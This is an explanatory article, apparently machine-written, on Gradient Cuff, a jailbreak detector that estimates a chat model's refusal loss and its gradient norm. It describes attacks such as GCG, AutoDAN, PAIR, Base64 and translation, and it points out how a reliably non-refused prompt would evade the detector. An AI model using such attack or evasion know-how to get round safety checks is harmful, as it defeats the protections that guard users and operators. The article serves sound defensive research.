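# Gradient Cuff: detecting jailbreak prompts from a language model's refusal loss

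## Jailbreak prompts and the problem of detecting them

Gradient Cuff is a method for detecting jailbreak prompts, which are messages written or altered so that an AI chatbot answers a harmful request it would normally refuse. The method takes its measurements from the chatbot it protects. Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho of the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed it with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research in New York. The three had already published RADAR, a detector of AI-written text, and they later wrote a second jailbreak defence, Token Highlighter. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) tested the method on two open models of about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, and they presented the results in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

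### Why a chat model refuses, and why it wavers

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it no tendency to refuse harmful requests. It learns to refuse in later safety training, which Meta describes for the first of the two models in *Llama 2* (2023). Trained annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with a safe answer to each, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those pairs. After a few thousand pairs, Meta moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several of the model's answers to a hostile prompt and picked the safest. Meta trained a separate reward model to predict their picks, then trained the chat model towards answers with high predicted scores. The model, which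 would draft a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars before this training, declined to do so afterwards. The annotators also disguised harmful requests with methods such as role play, misspelling and languages other than English. Vicuna starts from the same base model, but its developers fine-tuned it on 70,000 shared user conversations, and it refuses much less reliably.

Training of this kind shifts the probabilities of tokens without writing a rule into the program. The software then draws each token of an answer at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. One early token can settle the outcome, because an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. The same harmful prompt may therefore be refused on one try and answered on the next.

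Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common this is by sending 876 undisguised harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each with different random seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Noise in the computation and the judging explains some of these changes, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% changed label over only five runs. Requests for copyrighted text changed label most often and requests about self-harm hardly ever did. Within each model, the prompts that drew more compliance were also less stable.

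Larsen did not test jailbreak prompts, but the last pattern suggests that when a disguise partly works, a model that would have refused consistently will refuse on some tries and not on others. Hu and colleagues had noticed the same inconsistency with malicious prompts and built their detector, Gradient Cuff, on it. Gradient Cuff gives the model the same prompt repeatedly to estimate the refusal loss, which is the probability that the model does not refuse.

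### The six attacks

For their tests, Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and disguised each in six ways. Four of the attacks search for wording that works against a particular model. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses access to the model's internals to optimise a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, which it appends to the request. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm and keeps them fluent. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly while a judge model scores each attempt. It often needs fewer than twenty queries, according to the team's project page, TrustSafeAI. TAP extends PAIR by exploring many lines of rewriting as a branching tree. The other two attacks need no search. Base64 puts the request into a common computer encoding made of letters and digits, and the translation attack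 puts it into another language.

Hu and colleagues call the translation attack LRL, for "low-resource language", and describe its languages as rare in the model's training. The name is misleading, because the languages they used are German, French, Swedish and Simplified Chinese. All four are rare in Llama 2's pretraining text, at less than 0.2% each compared with 89.7% for English, but *Llama 2* lists them as the most common identified languages after English, with Chinese tied with Spanish and Russian. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) classes Chinese, French and German as high-resource.

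When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 translated harmful prompts, at most 2% of its on-topic answers were harmful in any high-resource language, compared with 25% to 38% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They also found a gap in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its share of harmful answers was 36% across five high-resource languages, down from 77% for the base model, but 57% across five low-resource languages, down from 80%. A good score on the translation attack is therefore weak evidence about how a defence would handle prompts in Hausa.

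### Two refusal rates

A defence can fail by letting a jailbreak through or by refusing a harmless prompt, so Hu and colleagues report two rates. The malicious refusal rate, or true positive rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts that are refused. The benign refusal rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that are refused. Both rates include prompts the detector blocks and prompts the model itself declines after the detector lets them pass.

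Suppose an operator tests a defence on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones. The detector blocks 60 of the jailbreak prompts, and the model declines 20 of the 40 that get through. The malicious refusal rate is 80%, because it counts refusals by both the detector and the model. Among the harmless prompts, the detector blocks 4 and the model declines 1, so the benign refusal rate is 5%. A detector that blocked every message would raise the malicious refusal rate to 100%, but it would also raise the benign refusal rate to 100%.

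Refusing even 5% of harmless messages can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 10 messages in 10,000 are jailbreak prompts, the defence in this example refuses 8 of them along with about 500 harmless messages. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because a system that never refused anything would miss every attack and still treat 99.9% of these messages correctly.

### The defences of early 2024

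Hu and colleagues argued that existing defences either missed some kinds of attack or refused too many harmless prompts. The perplexity filter, for example, catches the gibberish in GCG prompts but mostly misses fluent attacks such as AutoDAN. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the filter rejects any prompt above a cut-off. With the filter in place on Vicuna, all the GCG prompts ended in refusal, but only 1.4% of the AutoDAN prompts did.

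SmoothLLM makes many copies of a prompt, alters each at random and combines the model's answers, on the theory that a finely tuned attack stops working when its text changes. But the changes also garble ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues ran it with 110 copies and a fifth of the text altered, and found that it seldom refused harmless prompts but badly damaged the model's answers to them. Garbling sometimes helps the defence, because a jailbreak prompt can lose its harmful meaning, so the model gives an innocuous answer.

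Erase-Check runs a safety checker on the prompt and many shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. In these tests it rejected 99% of harmless prompts on Llama-2 and 86% on Vicuna, partly because it runs up to 110 checks per prompt. If each check independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 110 checks would still reject 1 − 0.98¹¹⁰, or about 89%, of harmless prompts. But Hu and colleagues also used the protected chat model as the checker, and a purpose-built classifier might have done better.

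Self-Reminder needs much less computation because it only wraps the user's message in instructions telling the model to answer responsibly. Hu and colleagues object that it makes a model overcautious. Their results support this for Llama-2, which refused 13% of harmless prompts under Self-Reminder, but not for Vicuna, which refused about 3%. The main problem with Vicuna was that it still answered more than half of the jailbreak prompts.

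Two further systems depend on extra training. LLaMA-Guard is a separate model that Meta trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The version in these tests has eight billion parameters, more than either of the models it was guarding. Safe-Decoding fine-tunes a copy of the protected model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then uses that copy to steer the original's choice of tokens. The paper's main reservation is the resources needed to train and run another model, since its aim was a defence that needs only the protected one. It also reports gaps in performance. With LLaMA-Guard in place, only 4% of the Base64 prompts aimed at Llama-2 were refused, and Safe-Decoding raised Vicuna's benign refusal rate to 28%. All these judgments come from the developers of a competing method, who also chose the settings.

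### Detection as a hypothesis test

Chen has since placed Gradient Cuff within a more general scheme. Chen (2025) defined computational AI safety as the set of safety problems that can be stated as hypothesis tests, in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, a short talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in April 2025. Chen (2026) develops the idea more fully in a paper of the same title, written for a July workshop on hypothesis testing at ICML (2026), another large machine learning conference.

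A binary hypothesis test decides between two statements of which exactly one is true. For jailbreaks, the null hypothesis H₀ is that the prompt is legitimate, and the alternative H₁ is that it attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The tester computes a number s from the prompt, the test statistic, and decides for H₁ if s exceeds a threshold η. Leaving aside the model's own refusals, the two rates become

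malicious refusal rate = P(s > η | H₁)

benign refusal rate = P(s > η | H₀)

Lowering the threshold η raises both the share of jailbreak prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts refused. The usual procedure is to choose an acceptable refusal rate for harmless prompts, find the η that produces it on a sample of them, and then measure how many jailbreak prompts the test catches. Gradient Cuff sets its threshold this way. Its statistic measures how sharply the refusal loss changes when the prompt's internal representation shifts slightly. The method is based on the finding, as Chen put it in the talk, that "jailbreaking prompts will show higher sensitivity than normal, harmless prompts".

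In the 2026 paper, Chen claims that one can "reformulate many of the associated problems as a standard hypothesis testing task", and lists five besides jailbreaks, including detecting AI-generated content, telling whether a model update will undo safety training, and finding out whether a given piece of data was used in training. Chen argues that once a problem has this form, engineers can apply decades of work in signal processing instead of building safeguards from scratch, and expects the framework to grow into "a new discipline". Chen also warns against pursuing safety through needless refusals, and considers a model a failure if it rejects too many harmless requests or is easy to jailbreak.

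The framing does not provide a way to tell which hypothesis is true. In a classical test, a statistician can specify the hypothesis in advance, which might be that the average of some measurement has moved. In generative AI, Chen said in the talk, "hypothesis testing cannot be predefined", because whether an exchange is unsafe depends on the context, how a company has deployed the model and even where the user is. The paper therefore uses a judge function J(x, y), which takes a prompt x and the model's output y and returns 1 or 0 as a stand-in for the truth. The judge may be a list of phrases such as "Sorry", or it may be another language model. Chen concedes that both are fallible, since a phrase list misses a jailbreak that makes the model comply in an apologetic tone, and a language model has its own biases.

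H₁ concerns what a prompt attempts, but the judge scores the model's response, so a failed jailbreak attempt satisfies H₁ and still gets a 0. The paper also defines a score of 1 as a successful jailbreak, yet its formula for the non-refusal rate works only if 1 means a refusal. These problems did not affect the labelling in the Gradient Cuff experiments, where Hu and colleagues knew which prompts were malicious because they had generated them. They used the phrase list there only to recognise refusals.

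After deployment, an operator has no such labels and faces an adversary who can change what H₁ looks like. The operator can measure s on harmless prompts before launch, but not on jailbreak prompts that attackers have yet to write. Choosing η therefore gives the operator some control over the benign refusal rate but no assurance about the malicious one.

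## How Gradient Cuff works

Gradient Cuff applies up to two tests, both based on the refusal loss, before the protected model responds to the user. In the first, the model answers the prompt ten times, and the detector blocks the prompt if most of the answers are refusals. If the prompt passes, the model answers ten altered versions of it, ten times each, and the detector blocks the prompt if the refusal rate changes too much between versions.

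### The refusal loss and the keyword check

Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses prompt x, given the randomness with which the software draws each token. The refusal loss is

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

so a prompt that the model refuses nine times in ten has a refusal loss of 0.1. Calculating p(x) exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible refusal, so Gradient Cuff estimates it from a sample. It draws N answers, gives each a score Y of 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and computes

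f(x) = 1 − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

In the main tests N is 10, so f can only be a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.16 when the model refuses a prompt half the time.

An answer counts as a refusal and scores 1 if it contains any of a list of stock phrases, such as "Sorry", "I apologize", "I cannot", "I can't" and "I am unable to". Hu and colleagues call these phrases "jailbreak keywords" and the scoring function JB, which is confusing because JB = 1 means that the model refused. TrustSafeAI's project page uses the opposite convention, with 1 for a successful jailbreak, but the resulting refusal loss is the same.

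The check takes little compute but makes predictable mistakes. If applied literally, it would count almost any letter of apology as a refusal, so Gradient Cuff could block a request for one. The check would also miss a refusal that used none of the listed phrases, such as a lecture on why the request is unethical.

### The surface around a prompt

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into an embedding, which in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers. Unlike a word, which can only be swapped for another word, an embedding can be shifted by any amount in any direction. A researcher can therefore shift a prompt's embeddings slightly and measure how often the model refuses the result, even though no text corresponds to it.

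Hu and colleagues used this to plot what they call the refusal loss landscape. They picked two random directions, u and v, and added αu + βv to the embedding of every token in a prompt. They varied α and β from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001 and averaged f over a set of prompts at each of the 1,681 grid points. They did this on both models for harmless prompts and for prompts made with GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens. The refusal loss tended to be lower for the GCG prompts, and the surface around them was steeper.

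One likely reason for the steepness is that adversarially generated prompts are brittle. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing some of their characters can spoil the tuned string. A shift in the embeddings could do the same while leaving the harmful request recognisable, and the model would then refuse again.

The plots leave out the other five attacks, so they are weaker evidence for those. A translated request, for instance, contains no finely tuned string that small changes could break. But readable prompts may be brittle too, since Robey and colleagues report that their defence also works against PAIR, which produces such prompts.

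### Estimating the slope

The natural measure of steepness is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each direction in which the input can move. Its length, the gradient norm, sums up the steepness in a single number. Developers usually calculate gradients by working backwards through a model's arithmetic, but here that route is blocked. The software picks discrete tokens at random and the keyword check returns either 0 or 1, and neither step has a usable slope. (Token Highlighter avoids the problem by using a different quantity, the affirmation loss.)

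Gradient Cuff therefore uses a zeroth-order estimate, which needs only the values of the function at slightly shifted inputs. It draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P, each with d = 4,096 entries from a standard normal distribution. For each vector it adds μuᵢ to the embedding of every token in the prompt, samples N new answers, and records the change in f:

Δᵢ = f(shifted prompt i) − f(x)

The estimated gradient, averaged over the shifts, is

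g(x) = (1/P) × (Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + … + Δ_Pu_P) / μ

In the main tests, P is 10 and μ is 0.02. Adding the same vector to every token's embedding moves the prompt's average embedding by that vector. It also keeps the problem at 4,096 dimensions for prompts of any length. Shifting each token separately would require 204,800 dimensions for a 50-token prompt.

The equation that Hu and colleagues published at NeurIPS lacks the factor 1/P, but their reported numbers make sense only with it. The omission may come from one of the works they cite for the formula, *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which describes an average over the random directions but gives a plain sum. Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote both papers.

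Liu and colleagues also explain why μ is hard to choose. A smaller shift follows the true slope more closely, but if it is too small, noise in the function hides the real difference. Noise matters a lot here because one extra refusal among ten answers changes f by 0.1, which becomes 5 when divided by 0.02.

The value of 0.02 applies to each of 4,096 coordinates. A random vector of this kind has a length of about √4,096 = 64, so the whole shift has a length of about 1.28. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses similar noise to detect factual errors. On Llama-3-8B, a newer model than the two tested here, its noise of 0.1 per coordinate was 14 times as long as the original embeddings, so noise of 0.02 would be nearly three times as long. If Llama-2 and Vicuna are even roughly similar, Gradient Cuff is comparing the prompt with points some distance away, not measuring the slope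 at the prompt itself. A large shift can still carry information, since the difference between correct facts and stubborn errors in that study persisted under much stronger noise.

The shifts also restrict who can use the method, because it requires feeding altered embeddings into the model, which an ordinary text interface does not allow. Hu and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model could deploy Gradient Cuff on it. A customer who can only send text could run the first test but not the second.

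### The two steps

Step 1 blocks the prompt if f(x) < 0.5, which with ten answers means six or more refusals. This makes an inconsistent model more consistent. If the model refuses a jailbreak prompt 70% of the time, an attacker gets an answer on 30% of tries without a defence. Step 1 blocks the prompt about 85% of the time, and the model still refuses 70% of what gets through, so the attacker's chance of an answer falls to about 5%. But if the model refuses only 30% of the time, step 1 blocks the prompt on just 5% of tries, and the attacker's chance falls only from 70% to 67%.

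Step 2 is meant to catch those prompts. It computes g(x) and blocks the prompt if the gradient norm exceeds a threshold t. If the prompt passes both steps, the model generates a fresh answer for the user, which may be a refusal.

The operator chooses σ, the share of harmless prompts that Gradient Cuff may refuse, and then sets t using only harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a σ of 5%, for example, it may refuse 50. If step 1 blocks 12 prompts, step 2 may block another 38. The operator ranks the remaining prompts by gradient norm and sets t to the 39th largest norm, so step 2 blocks only the 38 prompts with larger norms. If step 1 blocks more than 50, no value of t can meet the target.

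Hu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They removed conversations that the site's operators had flagged as toxic, very short prompts, and prompts that were not instructions. They set aside 100 of the rest for testing and used the others for calibration. A typical example asks for a funny love poem in the style of a caveman. Removing flagged conversations makes the remaining prompts more likely to be harmless, but it may also remove innocent questions on sensitive subjects, which a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse. If a model's users ask many such questions, its benign refusal rate could be well above σ.

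The threshold also depends on the model and on how it generates text. The team used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled each token from only the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability. At temperature zero the ten answers would be nearly identical, so f would almost always be 0 or 1.

Step 1 needs N answers and step 2 needs another N × P, so the most that the detector can require is

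N(P + 1) = 10 × 11 = 110

answers for each prompt, not counting the one the user sees. A prompt that fails step 1 needs only ten. The software can generate many answers in parallel, so the delay is much less than 110-fold.

### What the gradient norm measures

With these settings the gradient norm reduces to a simple formula. Each random vector has a length of about 64, and random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of Δ₁u₁ + … + Δ₁₀u₁₀ is therefore about 64 times √(ΣΔ²), where ΣΔ² is the sum of the ten squared changes. Dividing by μ = 0.02 and P = 10 gives

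gradient norm ≈ 320 × √(ΣΔ²)

If the model always answers the original prompt and always refuses all ten shifted versions, each Δ is −1, ΣΔ² is 10, and the norm is about 1,012. Hu and colleagues report a median of 1,013.24 for GCG prompts on Llama-2, and the same figure for the 75th percentile. One would expect a repeated value at a ceiling, provided the software uses the same random vectors for every prompt. Without the factor 1/P, the ceiling would be about 10,120, so the published equation cannot be the one they ran.

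The thresholds in the same experiment were 131.19 for Vicuna and 429.33 for Llama-2. The formula shows how much change each one allows when the model never refuses the original prompt:

| Refusals among the shifted versions | Approximate norm | Vicuna (t = 131.19) | Llama-2 (t = 429.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 5 of 10 answers, for one version only | 160 | Blocked | Passes |
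| 2 of 10 answers, for every version | 202 | Blocked | Passes |
| All answers, for one version only | 320 | Blocked | Passes |
| All answers, for two versions | 453 | Blocked | Blocked |
| All answers, for every version | 1,012 | Blocked | Blocked |

Llama-2's threshold is more than three times as high as Vicuna's because some harmless prompts also produce large norms on Llama-2. The model may be more likely to refuse when its input is disturbed. It may also apologise for not understanding a garbled question, which the keyword check would count as a refusal. GCG prompts have norms well above both thresholds, with a 25th percentile of 558 on Vicuna and 862 on Llama-2.

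The formula also implies a limit that Hu and colleagues do not report. If the model never refuses a jailbreak prompt, either as written or at any of the shifted points, the prompt has a gradient norm of zero and passes both steps. Gradient Cuff can amplify a model's existing tendency to refuse, but it cannot detect a prompt whose disguise removes that tendency altogether. An attacker therefore does best with a prompt that works reliably and keeps working when perturbed.

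The second limit is sampling noise. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the shifts make no difference, so the true gradient is zero. Two samples of ten answers will still often contain different numbers of refusals. The variance of f is 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009, so the expected square of each difference is 0.018 and ΣΔ² averages 0.18. This gives a norm of about 136, just above Vicuna's threshold, and such a prompt would fail step 2 on about four tries in ten. If the model refused it 30% of the time, the typical norm would be about 207. Llama-2's threshold is high enough that this noise would rarely cross it, since even a prompt refused half the time would typically have a norm of about 226.

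On Vicuna, then, step 2 can catch a jailbreak prompt because the model occasionally refuses it, whether or not the surface is steep. This helps detection because a model seldom refuses most harmless prompts even once, but step 2 can also block the harmless prompts that the model does occasionally refuse. Catching prompts this way also makes it harder to tell how much the shifts contribute. A useful control would be to generate all 110 answers from the unaltered prompt and block it if the refusals exceeded a small number, chosen to give the same benign refusal rate.

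### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Hu and colleagues support their estimate with a theorem about its accuracy. It assumes that the gradient of φ is L-Lipschitz, which means that the slope changes by at most L for each unit of distance moved. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gradient lies within a distance ε of the true one, and that larger values of N and P can reduce the error. The proof adapts a result from Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. It gives an error bound with three parts:

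ε = √d·L·μ + √d·ε_f/μ + r

The first part comes from using a shift of finite size. The second comes from ε_f, the sampling error in f. The third, r, comes from trying only P random directions.

At the settings used, the second part is 64 × ε_f / 0.02, or 3,200 times the sampling error. For a prompt that the model refuses 10% of the time, the standard error of f is about 0.095, so this part is about 304, more than twice Vicuna's threshold. Reducing it to 13, a tenth of the threshold, would take more than 5,000 answers at each point instead of 10. Adding more directions would not reduce it, and a larger μ would reduce it but increase the first part.

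The third part is even larger. With the same sampling error and a 10% chance of an unlucky set of directions, r must be at least about 1,050 for the proof to hold. That is more than the norm produced by ten complete flips, so the theorem rules out almost nothing when N = P = 10.

The proof also has gaps. The result from Berahas and colleagues requires a bound on the noise at every point used in the estimate, eleven here, but Hu and colleagues bound the probability of a large error at only one. The result also applies to the averaged estimate, not to the sum in Hu and colleagues' published equation. Finally, they use Ω, which they define as a lower bound, to state how δ and ε depend on N and P, but a guarantee of accuracy needs an upper bound.

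Berahas and colleagues conclude that the number of random directions should be at least as large as the number of dimensions, which for Gradient Cuff would mean at least 4,096 instead of 10. In their simulation with 32 dimensions, they needed 128 directions to bring the error below half the gradient's length about half the time. For a linear function with no noise, their formula gives a typical error of about 20 times the gradient's length with Gradient Cuff's 10 directions.

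An error of that size would be a serious problem for someone using the gradient to decide which way to move, as Berahas and colleagues intended, but a detector needs only the gradient's norm. In the same straight-line case, the estimated norm is about 20 times the true norm for every prompt, with random variation of roughly a quarter either way. The factor of 20 cancels out because the operator calibrates the threshold t with the same inflated estimate, so ten directions can be enough to distinguish a steep surface from a nearly flat one.

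## Results on Llama-2 and Vicuna, and the cost to ordinary users

In 2024 Hu and colleagues ran their main tests with σ at 5%, so Gradient Cuff could refuse at most 5% of the harmless calibration prompts. They tested it on the 100 AdvBench instructions under each of the six attacks and on the 100 harmless prompts set aside from Chatbot Arena. They averaged the translation attack's results over its four languages. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and reported the mean.

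The table gives the percentage of prompts refused under each defence, with the jailbreak figures averaged over the six attacks. It leaves out Erase-Check, which refused most harmless prompts on both models.

| Defence | Llama-2, jailbreak | Llama-2, harmless | Vicuna, jailbreak | Vicuna, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
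| Perplexity filter | 73.2 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Self-Reminder | 82.0 | 13.4 | 47.2 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-Guard | 76.0 | 4.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Safe-Decoding | 95.5 | 8.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 |

All these figures include the model's own refusals. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreak prompts with no defence, so Gradient Cuff added 51 percentage points. Llama-2's own refusals probably make up much more of its score. With the perplexity filter in place, which mostly misses fluent text, Llama-2 still refused 82.6% of the AutoDAN prompts, while Vicuna refused 1.4%. Most of Gradient Cuff's 84.2% score against AutoDAN on Llama-2 may therefore come from the model's own refusals.

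The benign refusal rates are too uncertain to rank most of the defences. Two refusals among 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Running five seeds does not narrow that range much, because each run uses the same 100 prompts. The test is large enough to show that Safe-Decoding refuses far more harmless prompts on Vicuna than Gradient Cuff does, but too small to distinguish a rate of 2.2% from 4.0%.

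### Results by attack

Refusal rates vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The next table compares Gradient Cuff with SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter on Llama-2. On Vicuna, the comparison is with LLaMA-Guard, because the other two defenses averaged only about 40% there. The figures are again percentages refused.

| Attack | Llama-2, Gradient Cuff | Llama-2, SmoothLLM | Llama-2, perplexity filter | Vicuna, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna, LLaMA-Guard |
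|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |
| AutoDAN | 84.2 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| PAIR | 77.0 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| TAP | 95.0 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Base64 | 80.2 | 54.6 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |
| Translation | 94.6 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 97.5 |

Gradient Cuff does worst against AutoDAN on Vicuna, where about half the prompts got an answer, compared with 43% of TAP prompts. Both attacks produce readable text, which Hu and colleagues did not include in their plots of the refusal loss.

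Much of Gradient Cuff's lead comes from Base64 attacks. Over the other five attacks on Llama-2, Gradient Cuff averages 89.9%, while the perplexity filter averages 87.0% with a small fraction of the computation. On Vicuna, LLaMA-Guard is well ahead without Base64, averaging 82.9% to Gradient Cuff's 69.2%. An operator worried about Base64 could look for it with a few lines of ordinary code.

Hu and colleagues claim that Gradient Cuff is the only defence they tested that detects jailbreaks well at an acceptable benign refusal rate. That is hard to reconcile with the results on Vicuna, where LLaMA-Guard's detection and benign refusal rates are similar to Gradient Cuff's. The claim is stronger if limited to defences that need no extra model, since none of the others came close to Gradient Cuff's detection rate on Vicuna without refusing most harmless prompts.

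### What step 2 adds, and the price of a lower threshold

To test whether measuring the gradient norm helped, Hu and colleagues removed step 2 and changed nothing else. They also ran the full method at several values of σ, including 3.4% and 13.4%. They chose these two values to match Self-Reminder's benign refusal rates on Vicuna and Llama-2, so that they could compare the two defences fairly.

| Setting | Llama-2, jailbreak | Llama-2, harmless | Vicuna, jailbreak | Vicuna, harmless |
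|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Both steps, σ = 1% | 79.7 | 1.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Both steps, σ = 3.4% | not tested | not tested | 66.5 | 2.6 |
| Both steps, σ = 5% | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| Both steps, σ = 13.4% | 96.8 | 7.0 | not tested | not tested |

On Vicuna, step 1 raises the malicious refusal rate by only six points over no defence, and nearly all the improvement comes from step 2. This is expected, since Vicuna seldom refuses a successful jailbreak prompt more than half the time. On Llama-2, step 2 at a σ of 5% adds 18.5 points to an already high rate.

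The operator's choice of σ matters most for Vicuna. Raising it from 1% to 5% catches 21 more of every 100 jailbreak prompts and refuses about 2.4 more of every 100 harmless ones. A service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day would refuse about 2,400 more of them. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the service gets.

The results can be sensitive to the choice of σ. On Vicuna, the refusal rate for AutoDAN prompts was 49.2% at a σ of 5% but only 24.0% at a σ of 3.4%. About half of the AutoDAN prompts that Gradient Cuff stopped in the main test must therefore have had gradient norms between the two thresholds.

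On Llama-2, Safe-Decoding refused more jailbreak prompts than Gradient Cuff in the main test, but it also refused 8.0% of harmless prompts. The same experiments allow a fairer comparison. When Gradient Cuff was allowed to refuse a similar share of harmless prompts, it refused 96.8% of jailbreak prompts, slightly more than Safe-Decoding's 95.5%, without training a second model.

Hu and colleagues also combined Gradient Cuff with Self-Reminder. Adding Gradient Cuff raised Self-Reminder's malicious refusal rate from 82.0% to 92.0% on Llama-2 and from 47.2% to 63.7% on Vicuna, with little change in benign refusals. But at the same σ, Gradient Cuff alone refused more malicious prompts and fewer benign ones than the combination did on both models. Operators who already use Self-Reminder would therefore gain from adding Gradient Cuff, but there is no reason to add Self-Reminder to Gradient Cuff.

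The harmless prompts used for calibration and testing all came from Chatbot Arena, so these rates may not hold for other users. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports an average benign refusal rate of 11.08% for Gradient Cuff on the larger Vicuna-13B, across several other sets of harmless prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that for GradSafe, another gradient-based detector, thresholds set on synthetic harmless conversations did not work on real ones.

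### Do the shifts matter, or only the number of answers?

On Vicuna, step 2 could catch many prompts simply because its 100 answers give the model more chances to refuse. Hu and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to this possibility, although they designed it to find the best use of a limited number of answers.

Gradient Cuff compares two ways of increasing the number of answers from ten to 40. The first ten are five answers to the original prompt and five to one shifted version. One series keeps five answers per prompt and increases the number of shifted versions from one to seven. The other keeps one shifted version and increases the number of answers per prompt from five to 20. With σ at 10%, adding shifted versions raised the average malicious refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points, while adding answers per prompt raised it by only 2.6.

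Both series ended with 40 answers, so the total number cannot explain the difference. Trying several directions seems to help, perhaps because a prompt may be sensitive to shifts in some directions and not in others. But the test does not isolate the effect of the shifts. In the series with seven shifted versions, 35 of the 40 answers came from altered prompts, compared with 20 in the other. That series also had fewer answers per point, which makes the gradient norm noisier.

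The number of answers does not explain the gap between Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM either. When both used 110 answers, Gradient Cuff refused 1.16 times as many jailbreak prompts on Llama-2 and 1.80 times as many on Vicuna. It had a large lead with any number of answers above 20.

### Keyword scoring

The refusal rates depend on a list of stock phrases. Any answer without one counts as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. This particularly penalizes SmoothLLM, because its garbled prompts sometimes lead the model to give an innocuous answer instead of a refusal. It may also distort the Base64 results, because a small model that fails to decode a request and replies with harmless nonsense is counted as successfully attacked.

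Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rescored the attacks with GPT-4 and LLaMA-Guard as judges. They describe the results as consistent with the keyword scores. On Llama-2, however, SmoothLLM was slightly ahead of Gradient Cuff after the rescoring, but 12 points behind it on the keyword scores. Which defense does better on Llama-2 therefore depends on whether the aim is to get a refusal or to prevent a harmful answer.

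SmoothLLM leads, but it makes the model much less useful. The benign refusal rate does not capture this loss, because a model can answer every harmless question and still get most of them wrong.

### Accuracy on exam questions

Hu and colleagues measured that kind of damage with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and chemistry. They gave the models no worked examples.

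| Defence | Llama-2, % correct | Vicuna, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 41.1 | 48.7 |
| Gradient Cuff | 37.8 | 46.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.1 | 30.3 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama-2 showed almost no measurable knowledge with SmoothLLM. The perplexity filter lowered scores the least. It can block prompts but not change them, so the undefended models must score at least as high as they do with the filter. Gradient Cuff therefore lowered Llama-2's score by at least 3.3 points and Vicuna's by at least 2.5.

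Hu and colleagues point out that Gradient Cuff does not affect accuracy on the questions it lets through, because the model answers the original prompt. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from refused questions. If Gradient Cuff refuses easy and hard questions equally often, Llama-2's drop from at least 41.1% to 37.8% means that at least 8% of the questions were refused. The same calculation gives at least 5% for Vicuna.

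Those rates are higher than the 2.2% and 3.4% measured on Chatbot Arena prompts, and the Llama-2 rate is well above the 5% that σ was meant to allow. Exam questions look unlike most chat messages, and a model may apologise or hedge more often when a shift garbles them. A threshold calibrated on general conversation may therefore reject more harmless prompts than intended when the model is used for something specialised, such as tutoring.

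### Running time and memory

Gradient Cuff also makes every user wait longer, including those whose prompts it never blocks. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on Vicuna by averaging the processing time over ten runs of one short prompt.

| Defence | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 26.10 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 | 26.10 |
| SmoothLLM | 4.24 | 42.75 |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 | 42.36 |

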